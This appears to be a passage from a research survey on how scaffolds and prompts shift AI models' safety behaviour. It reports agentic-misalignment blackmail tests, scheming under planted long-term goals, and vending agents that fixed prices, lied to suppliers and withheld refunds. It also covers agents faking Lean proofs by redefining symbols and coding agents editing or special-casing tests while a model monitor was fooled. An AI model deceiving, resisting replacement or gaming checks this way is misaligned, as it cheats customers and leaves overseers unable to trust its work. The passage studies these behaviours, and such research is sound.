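Six models answered the questions directly and in three scaffolds. The first was a ReAct loop with a calculator, a text search and a scratchpad. The second added a critic, which was another call to the same model that reviewed the draft for safety and accuracy. The draft could then be revised once. The third, map-reduce, split each question into sub-questions, sent them to separate calls known as workers, and combined their answers in a final call. Gringras registered the main hypotheses in advance and analysed 60,112 scored answers.

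Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time when they answered directly. ReAct and the critic each lowered this by 0.8 points, which is within the two-point margin that Gringras had set in advance for treating results as equivalent. Map-reduce lowered it by 7.3 points. These figures are averages, and results differed greatly between models.

| Model | Safe answers, direct | Change with ReAct | Change with critic | Change with map-reduce |
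|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

Gemini's figures leave out the questions about agreeing with users, because a different version of Gemini had answered them.

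The small ReAct effect is weaker evidence than it looks. The scaffold called the model again only after a tool call, and the model made one in 24% of the ReAct runs with data on tool calls. Most of the others consisted of a single model call with a different prompt, so they provide little evidence of how well defaults persist over a long loop.

### How map-reduce lost the answer options

BBQ, TruthfulQA and the agreement questions are multiple choice, but map-reduce workers received only their own sub-questions. Gringras logged the inputs to 150 map-reduce runs and searched them for signs of answer options. These signs appeared in 75 of the original questions, but in none of the 150 inputs to the first worker, three of 148 to the second and five of 125 to the third. The final call received the whole question, but it had to choose an answer using responses that the workers had written without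 seeing the options.

Gringras then added the answer options to every worker's prompt on 200 questions about bias and misconceptions. This recovered 91% of the loss for Opus 4.6, 66% for DeepSeek, 63% for Mistral and 40% for GPT-5.2, but none of the smaller loss for Llama 4. In a small comparison on 50 bias questions, DeepSeek lost 28 points in Gringras's map-reduce scaffold but only 4 in a version built with LangChain, a popular agent framework. Workers in the LangChain version also saw the original question. Much of the loss seems to come from information the workers weren't shown, though the two versions also used different prompts, which may have had an effect.

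Changing a question's format can bypass a model's defaults. Switching otherwise identical questions from multiple choice to open-ended raised measured safety by about 5 points on questions testing for bias, 6 on those testing for misconceptions and 20 on those testing for a tendency to agree with users. Part of these gaps may come from the grading, because a language model graded the open-ended answers while a program checked the multiple-choice ones. Scores hardly changed when three model calls each received the full question and a fourth combined their answers, so splitting work among several calls does not by itself make a model less safe on these questions.

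Map-reduce also affected refusals. Llama 4 refused 94.4% of dangerous requests when asked directly but 83.2% with map-reduce, and GPT-5.2's refusals of safe requests fell from 57.1% to 37.1%. Both changes could have occurred because the sub-questions dropped the words that made a request dangerous, or made a safe one sound dangerous, but the experiment did not isolate that cause.

### Opposite effects on agreement with users

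On the agreement questions, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points. But compared with asking the models directly, it lowered Opus 4.6's rate of independent answers by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points. To investigate, Gringras checked whether the sub-questions that each model wrote for its workers mentioned the user's politics, values or stated opinions.

| Model | Independent answers, direct | Map-reduce, all questions | Map-reduce, user's views not mentioned | Map-reduce, user's views mentioned | Share mentioning views |
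|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 49.0% | 32.2% | 46.0% | 18.7% | 50% |
| GPT-5.2 | 42.5% | 45.8% | 47.0% | 42.3% | 27% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.6% | 30.4% | 34.8% | 27.2% | 58% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 32.2% | 33.4% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 30% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 11.0% | 29.8% | 35.8% | 12.4% | 26% |

A plausible explanation is that the same scaffold amplified the default in Opus and bypassed it in Llama. Opus often passed the user's views on to the workers, whose answers could reinforce them. Llama usually left them out, so the workers answered with less social pressure. But the final call always included the user's description. Also, the questions that lead a model to mention the user's views may be the ones on which it would have agreed with the user anyway. Gringras did this analysis after seeing the results and treats it as exploratory.

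The model wrote the sub-questions, so it partly determined what information its workers received. A scaffold's effect on a default can therefore depend on the model, even when the scaffold's code is the same.

### Instructions that push a default too far

Gringras also tested whether the prompts inside a scaffold matter more than the number of calls. Three chains each made four calls but differed in how strongly they told the model to look for bias or common misconceptions. With the mildest instructions, accuracy on the bias questions changed by less than 4 points in every model, but with the strongest it fell in all six models, by 2.3 points for Opus 4.6 and 22.0 for Mistral. Most of the errors came from questions whose passages contained the answer. On these, the models replied that the answer was unknown 31.6% of the time, compared with 9.4% without the extra calls.

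The instructions seem to have amplified the models' tendency to answer "unknown". That answer is a good way to avoid stereotypes when the passage doesn't settle the question, but the instructions led models to choose it even when the passage did. The critic in the main study had a similar effect, raising accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6% when the right answer was "unknown" and lowering it from 84.9% to 67.9% when the passage settled the question. Yet the strongest instructions to look for misconceptions improved truthfulness in every model, by up to 18.7 points for Llama 4. A scaffold can therefore improve one default while making another worse.

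Gringras built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6. Excluding that model from the results reduces the map-reduce loss to 5.6 points. A more important limit is that bias, truthfulness, refusals and agreement with users are proxies. Gringras did not test whether scaffolds make models more likely to deceive people or help with serious attacks, and the small average effects of ReAct and the critic are no evidence that these two scaffolds don't.

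### Goals that reward misbehaviour

In 2025, Anthropic tested more serious behaviour in experiments on what it calls agentic misalignment. It placed models in simulated companies where harmful actions, such as blackmail, could help them avoid replacement or overcome another obstacle to their goals. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) reprints passages in which Anthropic reports that models from every major provider it tested showed at least some willingness to take such actions. Anthropic attributes these actions to deliberate strategic reasoning. At the time, it knew of no such case in real use.

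These scenarios show that a context can lead a model to do something its developers trained it not to do, but they don't show which part of the context is responsible. *Prism*, a report on an automated study of the same test, found that minor changes to GPT-4.1's prompt led it to use more indirect forms of blackmail, such as asking an ally to do it. The test's scoring missed these because it counted only threats emailed to the victim. A prompt that seems to prevent blackmail may only make it less direct.

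To separate the causes, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, varied 12 features of the context independently. The researchers, from the UK AI Security Institute, ran 23 models in 11 simulated settings, several of them adapted from Anthropic's, and collected more than 600,000 samples. They measured unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions that people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommends discontinuing the AI. They modelled its probability as

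$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(b + c_1 + \cdots + c_{12})}}.$$

Here $b$ is the starting point for a given model and setting, and each $c$ is the effect of one feature. A feature that doubles the odds raises a rate of 1% to about 2%, but a rate of 33% to 50%. The same sentence in a prompt can therefore change the rate much less for a model with a strong default than for one with a weak default.

Four features had the largest effects. Giving the model a goal increased unsanctioned behaviour, as did creating a conflict between its goal and people's wishes. Telling the model not to act in ways people would disapprove of reduced it, and instructions about whether to act independently or consult people also mattered. When a stated goal or a goal conflict clearly affected a model in one of the settings, the effect was in the expected direction 92% of the time.

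By contrast, whether the misbehaviour would achieve anything made little difference. This is some evidence against Anthropic's explanation, because a model that reasons strategically should misbehave less when its plan is unlikely to work. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that models may respond more to prominent parts of the story than to consequences. But the prompts conveyed a plan's chances of success more subtly than they did goal conflicts, so models may have missed the information about those chances.

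More capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflict. The largest effects were in Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, but they are hard to interpret. In one setting, a user asked the AI to send an email opposing an urgent purchase of computer chips. When there was a goal conflict, the models often asked the user for clarification instead of sending it. This counted as unsanctioned behaviour but may have been a sensible response to a tense situation. The Claude 4.5 models also often remarked that they were probably being tested.

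The researchers initially saw almost no unsanctioned behaviour and had to modify the settings to produce it. They tested those modifications on randomly chosen combinations of features and models to avoid building the expected result into the settings. The random selection makes the relative effects fairly credible, but the overall rates are poor evidence about ordinary use.

### A stated long-term goal and scheming

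Scheming means covertly pursuing a goal that conflicts with what people intended. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents in 400 scenarios, each with a short, ordinary task that the agent could complete honestly. In some versions, the prompt also gave the agent a long-term goal. For example, one agent had to audit a bank's computer systems while working to establish lasting access to them, so that the bank would have to keep using the agent.

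Without such a goal, and without pressure or hints, Ruan and colleagues' monitor labelled 22% to 32% of runs as scheming. Adding the goal raised the rate to 74% for o1, 76% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 79% for Qwen3-32B and 81% for Qwen3-8B. Adding pressure instead, such as a threat to replace the agent if it failed, raised the rate by only 2 to 8 percentage points. At this coarse level, the written goal strongly affected the agents' behaviour, as Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini would predict.

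The effect of hints about how to pursue the goal varied by model. A light hint brought both Qwen models to about 99%. The rate for o1 was 71% with a light hint and 98% with detailed guidance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached only 63% and 69% in the versions with hints, both below its rate with the goal alone. Ruan and colleagues take this as a sign that stronger guidance could not override some of Claude's training. This difference between models given the same hints favours the critics.

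Telling the agents that people would monitor their actions but not their reasoning raised the rate by about 5 points for o1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rather than lowering it. Ruan and colleagues suggest that this may have drawn more attention to the conflict.

The absolute rates are probably too high. Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in a version with a long-term goal and a hint. Their monitor also seems prone to false alarms. In a human-labelled sample, it caught every case of scheming, and its accuracy and precision were both 83.03%. Because it missed none, those two figures can match only if it also flagged every innocent run in the sample. The sample therefore does not show that the monitor can recognise innocent behaviour, and some of the runs counted in the 22% to 32% may not be scheming.

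An agent that pursues the long-term goal is also following its prompt, since the goal and the task came from the same text. Calling the agent misaligned therefore depends on assuming that the people in the scenario would not have wanted it to pursue that goal. When the agent hides what it is doing, the prompt has overridden the model's default of working honestly. A developer can read the goal in the prompt, but this offers limited reassurance, because "ensure your continued deployment" would not tell them whether the agent will sabotage a system or just do good work.

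### Explicit prohibitions and refusals from tools

A written rule might restore a default that a written goal has weakened. Järviniemi and colleagues found that instructions against misaligned behaviour had large effects in both weaker and stronger models, and the instruction to refuse in *AgentHarm* also helped. Gupta and colleagues added safety reminders to the system prompt, with similar but uneven results. Among requests a model had refused in chat, unsafe tool calls fell from 25% to 3% for Gemma, from 37% to 11% for Llama and from 63% to 39% for Qwen, but only from 25% to 23% for Mistral. A prohibition is therefore worth including, but the scaffold still needs to block dangerous calls itself.

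An instruction's effect also depends on where it appears. *Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) gave agents unanswerable questions. The agents often answered anyway, in many cases by copying a phrase from an irrelevant search result. For Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5, an instruction in the prompt raised the share of questions they declined to answer from 24.4% to 32.3%. When the search tool refused to return results, the share rose to 83.7%. For Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the prompt instruction had the larger effect. They declined 1.4% of the questions by default, 3.2% when the tool refused and 17.3% with the prompt instruction.

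A designer cannot tell from the text alone how strongly a model will respond to it. The larger Claude models may treat a tool's message as information to work around and the prompt as an instruction to follow, but these rates do not establish the cause. The behavior of a sixth agent, Search-R1, is easier to explain because its training had rewarded it only for matching the correct answer, never for saying it did not know. When the search tool refused, Search-R1 declined fewer than 1% of the questions and gave wrong answers to 94%.

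## Open-ended trials of agents running a business or a project

The experiments on goal drift and defaults put agents in situations that researchers had scripted, with a rule for what counted as a failure. An open-ended trial gives an agent one broad goal, such as making a profit, and lets it work for weeks or months among people or other agents with their own goals. There is no preset list of right actions, so researchers judge the agent by its results and by reading its records. *AutoVend* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run vending machines, notes that a seller's decisions affect stock and cash long afterward, and that final outcomes alone reveal little about why an agent succeeded or failed.

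### Claude's shop

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Anthropic's *Project Vend* reprints part of the system prompt, which told the agent to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, email suppliers, change prices, message customers on Slack and keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history would not fit in its context window. Andon Labs employees restocked the shelves and, without telling Claudius, also acted as the wholesaler.

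Claudius found suppliers for unusual products and refused requests for sensitive items, but it lost money. After an employee jokingly asked for a tungsten cube, others wanted them too. Claudius quoted prices without researching the cost, and its largest loss came from buying many metal cubes and selling them for less than it had paid. It also gave discount codes to customers who pressed for them and gave some items away, including a cube. An employee pointed out that a 25% staff discount made little sense when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius agreed and announced a plan to end discount codes, but offered them again within days.

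Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it too willing to grant requests. If so, the scaffold made this problem worse by letting customers bargain directly with the agent that set the prices. This explanation fits the discounts better than the other mistakes. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind, though ordering it would have pleased the customer and made a profit. Claudius may have brought back the discount codes because its goals drifted, or it may have lost track of its plan. Anthropic lists learning and memory among the main problems, which supports the second explanation.

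One failure had no obvious connection to the goal. On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee, and the next morning it said it would deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. It went back to normal after writing a note about a meeting with Anthropic's security staff that had not happened. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode, and one occurrence is not enough to tell how much was due to the model and how much to the scaffold.

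### Which changes to the shop helped

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report (2025) describes how Claudius performed with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then Sonnet 4.5. The business expanded to a second machine in San Francisco and others in New York and London, and weekly losses became rare. Anthropic and Andon Labs had also changed much of the scaffold.

| Change | How it worked | Effect, according to Anthropic |
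|---|---|---|
| Procedures | The prompt required Claudius to check prices and delivery times before it answered a product request | Among the most effective changes, with higher prices and more realistic waiting times |
| Tools | Claudius got customer records, a web browser, links for taking payment before ordering, and an inventory that showed what each item had cost | Helped a lot, especially the research tools |
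| Supervising agent | A "CEO" called Seymour Cash set targets and approved financial decisions | Not much help, and possibly a hindrance |
| Specialist agent | A separate agent designed and ordered clothing and other merchandise | Helped, and many of its products made a decent profit |

After the developers added the supervisor agent, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half. But the supervisor also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, which cost the shop the full price of an item instead of part of it. It refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. On some nights the two agents chatted until morning about "eternal transcendence". The developers stopped this with firmer prompts.

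Seymour Cash and Claudius ran on the same model, and Anthropic attributes their shared blind spots to this. The merchandise agent had its own job instead of approving Claudius's decisions, and Anthropic thinks the agent worked partly because of this clear division of roles.

These judgements come from observing one business as it changed, without varying the model and the scaffold independently, so they do not show how much each contributed to the improvement. Customer behaviour also changed, because Anthropic's staff had begun to tire of pressing for deals. The case for the procedures is stronger than the case for the other changes because it is clear how they worked. An agent that has to look up a product's cost is less likely to sell it below cost.

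Claudius still trusted people too easily. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire an employee as a security guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. Anthropic then let reporters at *The Wall Street Journal* test the set-ups from both phases. Futurism reports that the newsroom's agents started with $1,000, bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. Procedures that are good enough for ordinary customers may therefore fail when customers try to cheat the shop.

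Running more shops would make models easier to compare. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) covers seven real machines, six models and more than 500 users, but it reports total sales of over $14,000 rather than profits. Even a profit figure for each model would not be a fair test, because different machines have different customers.

### The same business in simulation

A simulation can give every model the same start, and its customers do not lose interest over time. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tested nine models on running a simulated vending machine, all in the same scaffold. The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It finds suppliers by searching the web and orders by email, and GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies. A helper agent stands in for the person who would stock the machine and collect the cash. Each day, a program calculates sales from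 prices, product range, weather, season and day of the week.

The scaffold is a basic loop that shows the model the last 30,000 tokens of its history and gives it three places to store notes. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent fails to pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth at the end, counting unsold stock at its wholesale price. Each model had five runs, and one person who had not seen the task before played once for five hours.

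| | Mean net worth | Lowest net worth | Average day on which sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human | $844 | $844 | Still selling at the end, on day 67 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

The scaffold was the same throughout, so the differences between models are due to the models and to chance, which played a large part. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had by far the highest mean, but it made money in only three of its five runs, compared with four for o3-mini. It sold nothing in its worst run, but in its best it tracked daily sales of each product and worked out that it sold more at weekends.

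Most breakdowns started on the morning of a delivery date given in a supplier's email, when the agent told its helper to stock the machine. The goods often arrived later in the day, so the helper reported an error. A person would probably have waited or checked again in the afternoon. In its worst run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and then reported the $2 daily fee to the FBI as theft. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and eventually gave him one second to pay $30,926.50.

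The scaffold and the simulated world helped cause the initial mistake, since a clearer delivery notice might have prevented it. The long decline afterwards was due more to the model. Whenever a model stopped using tools, the scaffold sent a message telling it to continue its mission. Claude 3.5 Sonnet replied that the business was dead and no mission could continue, but a similar automatic message led GPT-6 Astra to resume work on the shopping task. The scaffold's message was also too general to help in the worst o3-mini run, in which the model wrote its tool calls as ordinary sentences and made no valid call for about 1,300 messages. A scaffold that explained the formatting error might have rescued that run.

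Backlund and Petersson doubt that a growing context caused the breakdowns. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's sales stopped on average 51 days after its context had filled, and across the nine models there was almost no correlation (0.167) between when the context filled and when sales stopped. GPT-4o mini also did worse with a 60,000-token history than with 10,000. However, this evidence does not rule out forgetting. The scaffold dropped the oldest messages once the context was full, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote long daily summaries in its notes but never read them back.

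### Later models and questionable dealing

The second version of the test runs for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, this version adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds, and it bases the score only on the final bank balance. *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence* also describes a changed scaffold, with a context of 69,000 tokens, a reminder tool and a charge for every token the model writes. Scores from the two versions are therefore not comparable.

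In the second version, newer models have mostly earned more. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* gives year-end balances of $3,591 for GPT-5.2, $5,478 for Gemini 3 and $8,017 for Claude Opus 4.6. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy could reach about $63,000, but nobody seems to have tested this by playing a full year.

Part of Opus 4.6's success came from misconduct. Andon Labs' list, quoted in Inc., includes fixing prices, lying to suppliers about exclusivity and lying to customers about refunds. The agent once promised a customer a $3.50 refund for an expired chocolate bar but did not pay it, reasoning that "every dollar matters".

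A year earlier, another Claude model had been giving away tungsten cubes. The setting had changed as much as the model, so training may not explain the shift from too generous to too greedy. Claudius had instructions to make a profit, while the agent in Vending-Bench 2 has instructions to do whatever it takes to maximise its balance. Claudius also dealt with colleagues who argued back on Slack, while the simulated customer could only send emails. A fair comparison would run both models with both prompts and the same customers.

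Models given the same prompt still behaved differently. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 joined price cartels less often than earlier models, and that the company found none of the deception or power-seeking it had seen from Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 also earned much less than previous Opus and Sonnet models. In Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, the next model the company described, Claude Fable 5, falsely told a supplier that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price, and planned to make a rival dependent on it for stock.

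Opus 4.8 may have earned less because it was honest, or it may have been a weaker shopkeeper for other reasons. In the Arena version of the test, a later contest, several agents run competing vending machines and can email one another. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 paid customers $8.54 in refunds over six runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol paid $655 and still won. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) instead gives Opus 5 the highest average balance, $11,182. The two reports may use different measures of success, so the contest is only weak evidence that a model can pay refunds and still win.

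Opus 5 recognised at one point that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, but later proposed similar arrangements. It also broke 11 truces with competitors, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3. In one run it reasoned that ignoring refund emails would save money and tokens and carried no clear penalty. Andon Labs had built that incentive into the simulation, so penalising unpaid refunds might have changed the behaviour without changing the model. Each model's results in the Arena also depend on its rivals, because an agent cannot fix prices alone.

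### A hundred Gemini agents and a faulty grader

In a Google DeepMind experiment of September 2026, Paglieri and five colleagues ran 100 agents on a single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with the same core instructions but different mathematical specialities. The technology site tbreak summarises their paper. The agents had to prove 71 statements, ranging from easy exercises to open questions, in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check each step of a proof. They could post on a public board, message one another, and read a library that automatically stored every accepted proof. The researchers told the agents in the system prompt that proofs had to be mathematically genuine and that any attempt to bypass the checks would earn no credit.

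The grader checked less than the prompt implied. It searched for forbidden keywords, compared the fixed parts of the file with a template and confirmed that the code compiled, but it did not check that a proof established the intended statement. The agents solved 37 problems honestly in the first 57 minutes. Then an agent called prover-theta found that it could redefine Lean's symbols inside its own file. This meant it could make the statement to be proved mean "true", or make an assumption mean "false", from which anything can be proved.

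Other agents then read the accepted files in the library, copied the technique into their own notes and passed it on in messages (Kumari, 2026, *Can AI agents police each other?*). Within 27 minutes, fake proofs had filled the remaining 34 places.

| Group | Agents | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9 | Used the trick widely and shared it |
| Converts | 5 | Worked honestly at first, then cheated as the supply of open problems ran out |
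| Whistleblowers | 24 | Refused to use the trick, warned others and filed complaints |
| Unaware | 62 | Kept working on real proofs and never noticed |

Constantin (2026) reports in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them* that 14% of the agents cheated, but this headline figure makes the model look more honest than it was. Most agents never noticed the trick, so they never had to decide whether to use it. Of the 38 that noticed it, 14 (37%) cheated.

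All the agents had the same weights, so the split must have come from their assigned specialities, from what each had read by the time it learned of the trick, or from chance in sampling. The records of one agent that switched to the trick suggest that its context mattered. It took the threat of zero credit seriously at first, but after seeing the scaffold accept fake proofs, it wrote that the warning "now appears to be a bluff". To measure the effect of context, the researchers would need to run the same agents without the library, or with a grader that caught the first fake. The press accounts do not mention such a comparison, although tbreak reports that the same split recurred in independent runs.

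The whistleblowers had no power to stop the cheating. Several proposed sensible repairs to the grader, and one tested the trick privately, refused to submit the result and quit. But nobody was reading the complaints as they came in, and the agents could not remove a fake proof from the library. As a result, every remaining problem went to a fake proof, even though 86 agents did not cheat. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* makes the general point that a group of agents does not necessarily have the safety properties of its members.

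Paglieri and colleagues want agents to have rules for sanctioning one another and open channels that people can monitor. According to The Indian Express article *AI agents cheat, can they also catch cheaters?*, they argue that agents without legitimate channels will set up hidden ones. Their experiment shows that agents can use an open channel to expose cheating as well as to spread it. It did not test the argument about hidden channels, because every agent had open ones.

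## Tests with impossible tasks and tempting shortcuts

The faulty grader in Google DeepMind's experiment let agents get credit without proving anything. Researchers can also create such opportunities on purpose. They give an agent a task that it cannot complete as intended, or one that it can complete either honestly or through a shortcut, and count how often it stops, reports the problem or cheats.

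This kind of cheating is called specification gaming, or reward hacking. The agent satisfies the letter of a goal, or the rule that scores it, while defeating its purpose. The agent that had to make the calendar library's leap-year test pass can repair the code, or it can edit the test, changing the expected length of February 2000 from 29 days to the 28 that the faulty code gives. Either way, the agent can truthfully report that the test passes. But if it edited the test, the calendar is still wrong and no test is left to catch the error.

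When an agent edits a test instead of fixing the code, researchers may not know whether it couldn't find a fix or didn't look for one. Making the task impossible removes that uncertainty, because even a skilled agent can't pass honestly. Every pass must be a cheat, so researchers can easily count cheats by counting passes.

### Early cases in chess and AI research

In an early test of this kind, Palisade Research, a group that studies risks from AI agents, told models to beat a powerful chess engine and let them run commands on the computer that hosted the game. *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models* (2025) reports that the reasoning models o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 often tampered with the game instead of playing it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play would not work.

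METR found cheating without setting out to provoke it. Its June 2025 report on reward hacking described leading models such as o3 cheating in increasingly sophisticated ways on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. One agent altered the function that measures time to fool the scoring program. These tasks had honest solutions, so a high score alone did not reveal cheating. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) point out in *ImpossibleBench* that to detect cheating on such tasks, researchers have to read the runs themselves, which is expensive, or rely on another model's judgement.

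### Coding tasks that contradict their tests

To avoid that problem, Zhong and colleagues took ordinary coding tasks and changed the tests to contradict the specification. They used 103 single-file problems from LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, and 349 repairs to real software from SWE-bench Verified. They made two impossible versions of each task. In the one-off version, they changed the expected result of a single test, for example from 2 to 3 when the specification implies 2. In the conflicting version, they kept the original test and added a copy with a different expected result, so the code would have to return two different results for the same input.

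Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the changes. For the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues then discarded any altered test that either the known correct repair or the unrepaired code could pass. For the main results, they instructed the agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain the problem if a test was flawed. The agents could still read and edit the test files on the SWE-bench tasks. They could also submit several times, with feedback on which tests had failed.

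GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones. Claude Opus 4.1 cheated on 50% of the conflicting tasks and o3 on 49%, and the average for all eight models was 38%. GPT-4.1 cheated so rarely that Zhong and colleagues had only 13 of its runs to classify. GPT-5 cheated on three of the 103 one-off LiveCodeBench problems (2.9%).

The low cheating rate on LiveCodeBench is partly a result of the scaffold. The agent had no tools and could only submit code, so it could not edit the tests. When Zhong and colleagues gave the agents tools on LiveCodeBench, most models cheated more, even when they solved fewer of the original problems. On SWE-bench, a scaffold with more tools raised both cheating and honest performance. Zhong and colleagues suspect that models are more inclined to cheat in scaffolds with tools because developers do most of the later training in them.

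Zhong and colleagues also observe that more capable models generally cheated more. But the cheating rate reflects skill as well as willingness, because failed attempts to trick the tests don't count as cheating. Skill cannot explain why Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1 cheated less than the older Claude Sonnet 3.7, so that difference is better evidence that training changed the tendency to cheat.

The models also cheated in different ways. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests, which accounted for more than 79% of their cheats on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 spread their cheats over four methods. In one run, GPT-5 wrote an error code that counted as equal to any text, so two contradictory tests both passed. Other methods were recognising the test and returning the answer needed to pass, and counting how many times the test had called the code so as to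 change the answer on the second call. These three methods defeat the purpose of the rule against modifying tests without breaking it.

Agents cheated more on impossible versions of easy tasks than on impossible versions of hard ones, so desperation over a difficult problem is a poor explanation for the cheating. Zhong and colleagues suggest that even a shortcut requires some understanding of the software, and that an agent gains this understanding sooner when the software is simple.

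### Changing the prompt, the tests and the way out

The same models cheated at very different rates depending on the scaffold's instructions and the actions it allowed. All figures in this table are for tasks with conflicting tests.

| Change to the scaffold | Tasks | Model | Cheating before | Cheating after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
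| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | LiveCodeBench | o3 | Over 85% | 33% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict prompt instead of a loose one | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| Option to stop and call for a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Several submissions instead of one | SWE-bench | Average of all models | 33% | 38% |

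The strictest prompt may have worked because it told the agent what to do about flawed tests: look for them and, if it found one, stop and explain instead of shaping the code to fit. For GPT-5, this instruction nearly eliminated cheating, which a general ban on editing tests had barely reduced. All the prompts contained that ban, and none significantly changed performance on the original LiveCodeBench problems. The loosest prompt told the agent to implement the specification and pass all the tests. A second prompt left out the demand to pass, but GPT-5 and o3 still cheated more than 85% of the time.

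Part of that effect comes from a change in the goal. An agent told both to pass all the tests and to follow the specification has contradictory instructions, and tricking a test satisfies one of them. The 92% rate is weaker evidence of willingness to break rules than the 54% rate, because the strict prompt made clear which instruction mattered.

On SWE-bench, the strict prompt alone had a much smaller effect, and the difference for Claude Opus 4.1 could be due to chance. The scaffold may have undermined the prompt's instruction to stop if a test was flawed, because it required a fixed number of turns and returned a list of failed tests after each failed submission. Zhong and colleagues then let the agent end the run at once by submitting a phrase that flagged the task for human attention. Cheating by GPT-5 and o3 fell steeply, with only a small loss in performance on the original tasks, but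 cheating by Opus 4.1 fell much less.

Restricting access to the tests removes the opportunity to cheat without changing the agent's inclination to do so. When the scaffold hid the tests, successful cheating fell to nearly zero, but agents also did worse on the original tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance on those tasks and was particularly effective with Opus 4.1, which mostly cheated by editing the tests. Agents could still write code that recognised the test.

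A scaffold can also use another model to look for cheating. As monitors, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 caught 86% to 89% of cheats on LiveCodeBench but only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench. In one run, Opus 4.1 had to make a database program stop relying on outdated settings, but the altered test required the program to prefer them. Opus 4.1 wrote code that passed the test and justified it as backward compatibility. Opus 4 found the justification plausible and accepted the run, as a hurried human reviewer might.

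These experiments are the clearest evidence that a scaffold can suppress a model's tendency to cheat as well as provoke it, because they changed one feature at a time on the same tasks. Their weakest point is the claim that every pass is a cheat. In one published example, an error message must match both the name of a missing attribute and the name of the property that looked it up. A message that mentioned both would pass, and a programmer might consider that a reasonable compromise. Such cases could inflate the overall cheating rates, but they are unlikely to explain a fall from 54% to 9% on the same tasks.

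### GPT-6 Astra and out-of-scope attacks

The models in *ImpossibleBench* date from 2025. METR's three very different time horizons for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol show how much cheating can affect a measurement. The UK AI Security Institute has since measured behavior more serious than tricking a test, in a simulation it reported in September 2026.

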